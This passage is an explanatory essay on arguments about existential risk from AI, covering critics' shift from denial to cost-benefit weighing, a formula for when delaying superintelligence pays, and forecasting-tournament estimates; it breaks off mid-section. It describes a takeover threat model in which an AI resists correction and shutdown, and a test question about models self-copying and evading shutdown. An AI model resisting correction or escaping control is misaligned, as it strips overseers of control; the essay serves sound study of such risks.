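# From denying AI risk to weighing it: probabilities, irreversible loss and the burden of proof

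## What did critics of AI risk argue before and after they granted some risk?

The most extreme AI risk is that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Around 2010 to 2015, many of the best-known critics argued that such AI was too far off to worry about, or that machines have no motive to harm anyone. Since 2023, it has become common to argue instead that the chance of catastrophe is above zero, but that stopping or slowing AI would do more harm than it prevents.

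In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and worried researchers treat "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" as near-synonyms. They take extinction as the main meaning of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate, also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of life's potential for a good future. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) adopt his wider definition in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Under that definition, a world where people survive for ever under the control of machines could also count as a catastrophe.

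Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction. In the first, people do the harm, for instance by using AI to design a pathogen. In the second, the harm comes from the AI system's own goals. This route has more steps, and critics have attacked different ones. People find it hard to state exactly what they want, so an AI system may end up with a goal its makers never intended. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more resources, so it will tend towards both (Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence). If it can also improve its own design, it may quickly become a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. When its makers notice the mistake and try to correct it, it resists, and by then it is better at strategy than they are.

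The level of risk, or p, is the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe if development goes ahead now. A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in training or deploying the most capable AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in an open letter of March 2023, but no leading laboratory took part. A pause also has drawbacks, so critics who had argued about whether the danger was real could now argue about those drawbacks.

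### Too far off, and no motive

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, convened a panel on AI's long-term future. The panel reported "overall skepticism" about runaway self-improvement and large-scale loss of control, and suggested that researchers explain to the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were. The passages appear in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a catalogue of objections by a computer scientist who thinks nearly all of them are bad.

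Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made the doubt more precise in a 2011 magazine article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They were answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human capabilities by 2045. As AI Impacts reconstructs their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Scientists had barely begun to understand the brain, and they would have to speed up their progress massively to understand it well enough by 2045. Yet in a passage that the online collection *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, Allen and Greaves also wrote that they supposed a singularity "might one day occur", though they thought it was a very long way off.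 The writer Ramez Naam made much the same argument in 2014 in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*.

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on the site Robohub in November 2014, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that machines can perform tasks without understanding them. Software can learn to label pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is. Brooks thought the Roomba was perhaps the most wilful robot in the world at the time. It can find its way round rearranged furniture and circle a dirty patch until the dirt is gone, yet it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle and has no idea that houses exist. A malevolent machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than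 ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them. Brooks thought each of these was much harder than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch, which had taken engineers about a century. Brooks (2015) repeated the criticism in the title of *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told the interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* in February 2015 that he saw no "realistic path" from the systems his colleagues were building to the one that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared. He said he did not work on evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. A forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, quotes more of the interview, including his guess that such an AI might be hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, followed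 by "I don't know". Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the Mars line at a conference and admitted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about.

Allen, Brooks and Ng never quite claimed that superintelligence was impossible, which was a rarer position. Yampolskiy quotes writers who held that only a person ignorant of human intelligence could imagine a computer with more wisdom or intuition than ours, but he also observes that most doubters give superintelligence a very small probability, "usually not zero".

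Brooks's own evidence fits badly with his claim that human-level AI will take centuries. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when it would arrive. Experts and amateurs made similar predictions, and both tended to put its arrival fifteen to twenty-five years after the year they were writing. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive. But then he can't know that it will take centuries, and earlier dates must be given some probability. Yampolskiy makes this argument against everyone who dismisses the risk because such AI is far off, and he adds that methods for making these machines safe may take longer to develop than the machines themselves. Ng's remark about Mars assumes the opposite, that the work can wait.

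In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised Brooks for clearing up myths about current AI, but complained that the dispute had become about what people associate with the word "AI" rather than the specific claims Bostrom had made, which critics could have answered. The complaint is fair where Brooks discusses motive. He argued that deep learning gives a machine no intent or wants, and that evil towards humans requires both intent and an understanding of human motives. But one route to catastrophe requires only a badly chosen goal and the means to pursue it, without any evil.

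Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did answer that version. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that evolution built the desire for resources and influence into people, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. In reply to the objection that a robot told to fetch coffee might flatten everything in its path, LeCun said that its designers would have to be both extremely talented and extremely careless. Yampolskiy points to research on how such drives can arise without anybody programming them. LeCun's argument is still better than Brooks's. It also differs in kind, because it relies on how engineers are likely to behave and so leaves some risk.

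### Granting the risk

In a November 2023 Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that people who worry about AI like to begin by asking for your p, or estimate of the risk, and that zero is "obviously not the right answer". He then turned to weighing that risk against the productivity gains AI will bring, as an economist at Stanford had recently done. He wrote of the result, "You still end up pretty scared."

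This admission is remarkable for a column on the optimistic side, and it explains why Cowen disputed the terms of the calculation instead of resting his case on it. He argued that humanity already faces risks from nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and needs better science to limit them. AI is one way to get that science, so he thought it more likely to lower the total risk than to raise it. If he is right, there is no trade-off, because going ahead makes people both richer and safer. Cowen conceded that nobody has a scientific way to measure whether the total risk rises or falls. He chose the world with more intelligence in it, which is defensible but only a hunch.

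He also proposed asking what to do given that "we're not going to stop AI", and answered that people should work to make it safer. This fits poorly with his remark that pressing "stop" or even "slow down" on the printing press or electricity would have been a mistake, because warning against stopping a technology makes sense only if someone could stop it.

Cowen also found little peer-reviewed research supporting the pessimists, nothing like the body of work on climate change. He added that markets were calm, even though a trader who expected the end of the world could probably profit from the turmoil before it. Calm markets are evidence of low risk if trouble would build slowly enough for traders to collect, but a sudden loss of control would give them no time to do so. Both points, if sound, lower p, but they don't change what would be lost through a delay.

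Other writers focused on the trade-offs of restricting AI. *Should we pause AI*, in City Journal, did not ridicule predictions of doom, but it disclaimed pessimism and expressed the fear that dire warnings would halt a technology of immense potential. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people debate AI regulation without mentioning trade-offs and cited the call for a global pause as an example.

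The cost-benefit argument is recent, at least in the academic literature. In 2021 Yampolskiy sorted more than thirty objections into six categories, but listed the claim that AI's benefits dwarf its risks only among topics for future work. Swoboda and colleagues chose the three sceptical arguments they considered most popular in the media, and none was a cost-benefit argument.

Lawyers who want states to regulate AI start from the same concession. Druzin and colleagues write that people generally agree the risk is non-zero but not on its size, and that most experts who warn of it do not claim a high probability. From this they derive a legal duty of precaution.

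### Who changed their mind

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is the clearest case of a critic who came to grant some risk. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2016 he responded to the extinction scenario by asking whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. In 2023 he told a meeting of chief executives that AI poses an existential risk, but he was worried about malicious use by people, a shorter route to catastrophe than AI escaping human control. This concern is consistent with his earlier argument about the off switch. The AI researcher Etzioni moved in the opposite direction. Yampolskiy counts him among the sceptics but remarks that he was an early leader in AI safety.

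Unlike Schmidt, Cowen did not change his position. He had already acknowledged the danger when he urged going ahead with AI in a March 2023 essay, and he continued that argument in his November column. Ng granted from the start that the danger was a distant possibility. Bostrom, who is on the worried side, worked out in a 2026 paper how much risk the benefits of AI might justify. By 2023, then, the question people argued over had changed more than the beliefs of particular critics.

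In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) rejects outright the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity, calling it a "profound category error". He argues that living things have goals because evolution primed them to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the position of people who worry about AI risk unscientific and demands to know what would falsify it. That is a reasonable question, but he doesn't apply it to his own forecasts. For example, nobody could have tested in 2023 whether AI would go on to cure all diseases, one of the benefits he holds out. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating the essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate in the opening pages but as mere code when he turns to its dangers.

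Andreessen also warns against holding AI back. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2023) summary of his essay, the real risk is failing to pursue AI aggressively in the United States and the West. Because Andreessen puts the danger from AI at zero, he has nothing to weigh against this risk. His firm, a16z, has since reissued a talk about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), and still describes fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced.

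### Which objections survive

A critic who puts p above zero can no longer rely solely on Andreessen's argument that it is a category error to think machines have goals, because that argument implies a probability of zero. A critic who, like Schmidt, fears only what people will do with AI can still deny that machines have goals. LeCun's confidence in engineers can still be a reason for a low p. Critics can also still argue that the danger is far off, but this no longer excuses anyone from thinking about it, and Ng's point becomes a narrower claim about when safety work starts to become useful.

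The argument that past predictions of disaster failed also keeps some force. Reason's 2023 article *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* relies on it, citing Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at about three to one against human survival, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who a few years later forecast hundreds of millions of deaths from famine in the 1970s. Failed predictions of famine are good evidence that experts exaggerate, but failed predictions of extinction are weaker evidence because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

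Swoboda and colleagues examine arguments that a critic can make whatever the value of p. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter.) The first is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by feeding hype and investment and by giving technology executives control of the policy debate. They find little support for it. ChatGPT is a more plausible cause of the investment boom, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed bills on deepfakes in the same month of 2024 that he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They accept that there can be some trade-off in attention and money, so the argument is much weaker but not fully refuted.

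Another argument traces the danger to human frailty, such as recklessness or malice, and concludes that fixing it would make research on superintelligence unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the premise is doubtful if "frailty" means specific failings, and uninformative if it covers every human mistake. They add that people may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which frailties matter.

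The most durable of the three arguments relies on checkpoints. People would have to build a superintelligence, give it control of energy and chips, automate the whole economy and let it near weapons, and they could refuse at each stage. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues dismiss the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, arguing that it could hack, persuade or trade its way past them. Much of this follows from how they define superintelligence, and a critic may fairly ask how intelligence alone would give a system physical resources such as power stations. They take the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build one, more seriously, but doubt that developers would recognise the moment or agree to stop, citing the failure of the proposed 2023 pause.

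Pinker's advice is hard to combine with Cowen's column. A critic who relies on "don't build one" assumes that people can stop and that at some level of danger they should. Someone who believes nobody is going to stop AI can't offer that reassurance and needs another reason to think the risk is tolerable.

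## What must be estimated once the risk is granted?

Someone who puts the level of risk, p, at zero needs no other numbers. No delay can lower a risk of zero, so even a tiny cost of waiting settles the matter, as it did for Andreessen. A critic who puts p above zero has to weigh, and weighing takes several estimates:

- The level of risk, p, if development goes ahead now.
- The risk reduction from delay, meaning how many percentage points a given delay takes off p. If a two-year pause would bring p from 10% to 7%, its risk reduction is three points.
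- The cost of delay, meaning the lives, income and opportunities lost because the benefits of AI arrive later. It depends on what AI would achieve, and on what medicine and science would achieve without it.
- The size of the loss in a catastrophe. Everyone alive would lose the rest of their life, which might have been a very long one if AI could cure ageing. Humanity would lose its future.
- Whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now, or will exist anyway, count. On an impersonal view, the good of possible future people counts as well.

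People disagree about the last of these even before they consider the facts. Matthew Barnett, one of the most persistent critics of pausing AI, rests his case for speed on the billions of people alive today, who would get faster medical progress, more wealth and a greater variety of products (*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, January 2026). He says that, in his experience, people almost never ask about the next billions of years except when they argue about AI.

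The person-affecting view is usually more favourable to going ahead than the impersonal view, because it leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. If a delay is justified even on the person-affecting view, the impersonal view will normally favour it too.

### Testing a one-year delay

Suppose we must choose between launching superintelligence now and launching it a year from now, and we count only people alive today. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill everyone, while a successful launch would end ordinary death. The better choice is then the one that gives the average person the higher chance of living to see a successful launch.

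Let m be the share of people who die in an ordinary year, and d the risk reduction from waiting a year. If the launch happens now, a person's chance is 1 − p. If it happens in a year, the person has to survive the year, with probability 1 − m, and the launch has to succeed, with probability 1 − p + d. Waiting is better when

(1 − m)(1 − p + d) > 1 − p,

which rearranges to

d > m(1 − p) / (1 − m).

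The term m(1 − p) is the share of people who would die during the year of waiting but whom an immediate launch would have saved. We divide by 1 − m because people who die during that year get nothing from the safer launch. With real death rates, this division barely changes the answer.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts ordinary deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. In a population of roughly 8.2 billion, that makes the yearly death rate m about 0.75%. If the risk p is 10%, a year's delay must lower it by about 0.68 percentage points to be worthwhile. If p is 50%, a reduction of about 0.38 points is enough.

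| Level of risk (p) | Points a one-year delay must remove | The same as a share of p | Points needed if AI prevents only a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.74 | 37% | 0.074 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 6.8% | 0.068 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.76% | 0.038 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08% | 0.008 |

The threshold falls as p rises because the people who die during the wait had less chance of being saved. The third column matters more in practice. Someone who puts p at 2% should support a year's delay only if it removes more than a third of the danger, which is a lot to expect from twelve months. At 50%, removing less than a hundredth is enough. If p is below about 0.75%, no one-year delay meets the threshold, even one that makes AI perfectly safe.

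The last column assumes that successful AI would prevent only one in ten ordinary deaths, rather than all of them, so nine-tenths of the people who die during the year would have died anyway. An immediate launch leaves a fraction (1 − p)(1 − 0.9m) of people alive at the end of the year, and waiting leaves (1 − m)(1 − p + d). The threshold is exactly a tenth of what it was, or about 0.068 points at p = 10%. So a critic who counts every death in the world against a pause must assume that AI would have prevented nearly all of them.

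Slow medical progress does not lower the threshold in the same way. New treatments need trials and time to spread, so superintelligence might take ten years to end ageing. But launching a year later would still delay the cure by a year, and people would die in that extra year whom the cure could have saved.

### What the formula omits

The formula leaves out income and comfort, and including them increases the loss from delay. It also leaves out a benefit of delay, since even a year's delay that did nothing for safety would give everyone another year before a possible catastrophe. That year matters a great deal if success would bring only a few extra decades of life, but little if it would bring centuries, unless p is very high.

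The world may also become more dangerous during the wait. One researcher who favours delay guesses that there is about a 1% chance each year of a shock, such as a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic, that could leave worse people or institutions in charge of building superintelligence. Cowen's argument that AI would protect humanity from other dangers is another reason against waiting. But medicine may improve without superintelligence, which would reduce the number of deaths attributable to a delay, and people may learn during a pause how high p is.

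Some existential catastrophes, such as permanent rule by machines, might let people alive today live out their lives. Someone who cares only about survival should therefore use a smaller p than the one people usually quote, and a smaller risk reduction.

Counting future people changes the threshold most. They would lose very little from a year's delay, since the benefits of AI would still reach almost all of them, but they would lose everything if humanity went extinct. If they count equally, the threshold falls close to zero. Barnett objects that with more than 10²³ possible future people in the sum, the billions alive today hardly matter, and he rejects any moral theory with that result. But many people who support a pause don't need that theory. They want their children and grandchildren to have ordinary lives, which doesn't require caring about the next billion years.

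Even "people alive today" becomes vague over longer delays. If AI kills everyone in 2035, the victims will include children born after 2025. A strict person-affecting view excludes them if the choice affects whether they are born. Most people would find it strange to leave a nine-year-old out of the death toll.

### How the old denial can return

The formula has p on one side and the risk reduction on the other, and either can change without the other. Bostrom's models of when to launch also take the initial risk and the speed of safety progress as separate inputs. In these models, very slow progress usually favours an earlier launch because waiting reduces the risk so little.

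A critic can therefore grant a p of 50% and still oppose a year's pause, as long as he believes that the pause would lower p by less than 0.38 points. He doubts that waiting would reduce the danger much, whereas the old critics denied that there was much danger. These claims need different evidence. A Roomba's inability to tell a person from a chair may be a reason for a low p, but it isn't evidence of whether another year of safety research would work.

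Cowen's remark that "we're not going to stop AI" makes most sense as a claim about how much risk a delay would remove. If one laboratory waits while its rivals carry on, its delay removes almost no risk, whether p is 1% or 60%.

Critics who argue that delay is useless rarely mention that if p is very high and time doesn't reduce it, the best choice may be never to launch. In Bostrom's model, never launching is best when the initial risk is extremely high and safety progress is negligible. So these critics also need p to be below the break-even risk, the level at which launching and stopping for good are equally good. That level depends on how much the benefits of AI are worth.

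### Barnett and his opponent

Barnett defended this kind of position in an online exchange about pausing AI. He thought it reasonable to accept a tiny increase in existential risk to save billions of lives. His opponent replied that Barnett seemed to be imagining a pause of several decades that hardly lowered the risk. The opponent thought a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years or less was feasible and could cut the risk by about half or more, because it would massively increase total safety work. Barnett answered that they probably disagreed about the facts. He doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would remove more than a tiny amount of risk, and he acknowledged that he hadn't said much to justify this.

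The formula shows how much depends on that doubt. For a five-year delay, m is the share of people who die in five years, about 3.7%. At p = 10%, the pause has to cut the risk by about 3.5 percentage points, and halving the risk cuts it by five. A five-year pause that halves the risk therefore meets the condition for anyone whose p is above about 7%, even if future people count for nothing. If the opponent is right about the facts, Barnett's moral view supports his conclusion only if his p is also low.

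He does seem to have one, since he has said that his case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low. In another discussion, he worked through an example with p at 2%, a figure from an old post by the person he was arguing with, and supposed that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die in each of those years, so 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die while the pause removed one percentage point of risk. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the starting figure. At p = 2%, no ten-year pause could pass this test, because even one that removed the entire risk would remove only two points while 8.3% of the population died. The other person had meant the 2% as a lower bound that was easy to defend, and expected a pause to remove notably more than one point a year.

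Barnett and his opponent also disagreed about how much existential risk is worth accepting to get AI a year earlier. Barnett thought that common-sense morality would accept something closer to 1% than 0.1%, citing how much people spend on health care compared with preventing extinction. His opponent thought about 0.1%, because people care more about children living full lives than about old people living longer. Without the danger of other shocks during the wait, this figure fell to 0.002%. A third participant guessed that society would accept only about 0.01%.

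These are large differences, but they would lead Barnett and his opponent to different decisions only if a year's delay cut the risk by between 0.1 and 1 point. Both should want the delay if it cut the risk by three points, and neither should if it cut the risk by a hundredth of a point, at least while other shocks remain a danger. They disagree mostly about what a pause would achieve.

### Reasons for and against a large risk reduction

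Bostrom gives the best reason to doubt an early pause, although he was not writing about this exchange. Before the dangerous systems exist, safety researchers have to practise on weaker ones, and they can't test their methods on the algorithms that will matter because they don't know which those are. He expects progress to speed up once researchers can study the real system, then slow down as they use up the easier ideas. If he is right, a five-year pause now might achieve less than a six-month pause once that system is available, and the later years of a long pause would add little.

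The same argument supports the opponent, who specified a well-timed pause. A short pause after researchers have a powerful system, but before anyone releases it, would fall in the period when Bostrom expects the fastest gains. An early pause could still help if it gave governments time to prepare for the later one, but that argument is more about politics than research.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts numbers on the more hopeful view. He describes five levels of effort. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7%. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D leaves a small team inside a company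 with limited computing power. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort, and he puts its takeover risk at 75%. He has since become less optimistic about Plan A and puts its risk at about 19%, compared with about 45% for Plan D.

Even the less optimistic figures leave a gap of 26 points. At p = 45%, a ten-year delay has to remove only about 4.3 points to pass the test, so Greenblatt's estimates would justify the delay about six times over. But his plans differ in effort as well as time. Governments willing to sign Plan A would also spend more on safety, share more information and accept stricter controls, and some of this would reduce the risk without any delay. Only the part of the 26 points that needs the extra years counts in favour of waiting. His numbers are also one person's judgement, and the revision of the Plan A figure from 7% to 19% shows how uncertain they are.

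A decade has become a popular length for a proposed slowdown. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, who supports such a slowdown, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. For a person who counts only people alive now and puts p at 10%, ten years of waiting must remove about seven of the ten percentage points to be worthwhile. At p = 50%, it must remove only about four of the fifty. The proposal is therefore much easier to defend for someone who thinks the danger is great, or who counts future people. Its supporters also hope to give governments time to deal with job losses and concentrated power, which the formula leaves out.

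For practical reasons, a pause may achieve less than its supporters hope. Some supporters of a negotiated slowdown have tested it in war games and report that the agreement often breaks down. Safety methods can also fail together. One optimistic guess is that a very good effort, using fairly ordinary machine-learning research, could cut takeover risk from 50% to 5%. A critic replied that this was implausible because the methods are likely to succeed or fail for the same reasons, so ten of them do not give ten independent chances.

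### What evidence could settle it

Researchers could test parts of the dispute, though they cannot compare history with and without a pause. They could take one powerful model, leave its abilities unchanged and give a safety team a year to work on it. Outside testers would measure its dangerous behaviour before and after, using tests the team had never seen. A steep fall would support the opponent's claim that time and effort make models safer. If the model improved only on problems the team already knew about, Barnett's doubt would look better founded.

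A second comparison, of how well safety methods developed on one generation of models work on the next, stronger one, would help decide when to pause. If the methods keep working, early safety work is useful and an early pause can help. If they keep breaking, a pause would help later, when the dangerous system is available for study.

A pause reduces risk only if laboratories and governments put more people and computing power into safety while it lasts. Laboratories could start publishing now how many people and how much computing power they devote to safety, and critics could then point out if those figures did not rise during a slowdown.

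Supporters of the ten-year plan have also described a survey of how likely researchers think success would be with different amounts of extra time. The answers will be opinions from people the organisers chose because they respect their judgement. Still, most surveys collect only estimates of p, and the weighing requires estimates of how the risk changes with years of delay.

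## How far apart are the probability estimates, and can a critic refuse to give one?

Published estimates of p, the level of risk, run from less than one in a million to more than a half. Long arguments between people at the two ends have barely moved either side. Some critics conclude that nobody knows and decline to give a number, but most of them still hold firm views on whether to slow AI down.

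### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions for policy, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The other 89 were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other sources of risk. The tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for explanations that improved other people's predictions.

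The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, a wider category that includes disasters humanity would survive, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), FRI reported that experts and superforecasters were further apart on AI than on any other danger and closest on nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other in four months of discussion.

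Both sets of numbers are open to doubt. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in such dangers. Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When FRI surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One FRI employee, speaking for himself, thought this had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Still, an effect a thousandth of that size could explain the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

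The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

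The mistake about AI progress counts mainly against people whose low p depends on AI developing slowly. It does not show that the experts are right about extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions, and FRI found no correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their views of long-run risk.

### Pairing sceptics with worried forecasters

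Some critics of the tournament suggested that the two sides had not understood each other. Partly to test this, FRI ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing on a forum and meeting in video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were mostly AI safety researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

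Participants had to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's because it excludes permanent rule by machines.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
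|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said their reason was how politicians and the public had reacted to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than anything the sceptics had said. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely.

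If the probability estimate fell because people expected governments to act, a government can't cite the lower estimate as a reason not to act.

Each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as that group did, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the disagreement came from broader differences in outlook. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. Worried participants started from what has often happened to other species, such as large mammals, when a more intelligent one arrived.

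The groups' estimates were closer over longer periods. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. Over the next thousand years, sceptics saw a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and worried participants saw a 40% chance. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

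These sceptics are far from Andreessen, who puts the danger at zero. Several of them thought their own numbers alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." They give a low probability for this century because they expect AI to take a long time to get from outperforming people at most mental work to having power over them.

Asking about extinction may also make the disagreement look wider than it is. Ryan Greenblatt made this complaint in a comment on FRI's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024). He thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind, and found the focus on it possibly misleading. But the choice of question can't explain the whole gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 1% among sceptics and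 32% among worried participants.

### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250, and everyone made forecasts on the most promising ones.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and would raise p from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median worried participant gave it a 25% chance. A negative answer would reassure the worried group a little, because years would have passed without an ability they thought plausible.

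Even so, for a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics' low starting point makes this almost unavoidable. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. So someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that evidence will raise their estimate above 1%.

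Different developments would also change each group's estimates. Sceptics would become more worried if AI killed people in two separate events, the second worse than the first, or changed the result of an election on its own initiative. A theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI would lower the worried group's median estimate from 25% to 2%, but would not change the median sceptic's. Each group also said it would change its mind if respected people on its own side did. Faster economic growth, though much discussed by commentators, made no difference to the median member of either group.

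Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to estimate p if governments enforced an international pause in AI development of at least six months before 2030. The median worried participant said 9%, compared with 21.75% without the pause, and the median sceptic said 0.09%, compared with 0.10%. The test in the last section weighs lives lost while waiting against lives saved by a safer launch. By that test, a six-month delay has to remove about 0.3 percentage points of risk for the worried participant and 0.38 for the sceptic. The worried participant's estimate falls by 12.75 points, more than forty times what is needed, while the sceptic's falls by 0.01 points, about a fortieth of what is needed.

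But the drop of nearly 13 points is not an estimate of what the pause itself would achieve. A world whose governments agree to a pause and enforce it would also be more cooperative than ours and probably more alarmed about AI, and most participants seem to have included such differences in their answers. They spent only about ten minutes on the question, and the researchers calculated the figures for a world without a pause from the participants' other answers.

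### Cowen refuses to estimate

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, posted on his blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023, Tyler Cowen argues that most Americans alive today have lived in a bubble "outside of history", with American dominance abroad and no radical technological change at home. He thinks AI will end at least the second of these, and that nobody can foresee its effects, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels at the start. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about predictions of catastrophe, which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other future a person might imagine.

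Cowen also suspects that thinking and arguing about the subject at length makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated society might hold together.

He then considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is impossible. The old stability will end anyway, so the question is whether people get something in return for the upheaval. AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership, whereas waiting might let China build it first. He sees no prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

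The claim that every scenario is unlikely is less reassuring than it sounds, because one of them will still happen and many may be bad. Cowen's agnosticism is also uneven. He says nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of such a technology, yet he expects the good to outweigh the bad "considerably" and is confident that countries won't cooperate. He may be right on both points, but they are forecasts, and his argument depends on them.

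His point about stability is better, because the alternative to AI is not a safe and unchanging world. But this doesn't show that we should go ahead now rather than in a year, unless the world without advanced AI becomes much more dangerous in that year.

### Two replies to Cowen

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander considered three possible stronger versions of Cowen's argument.

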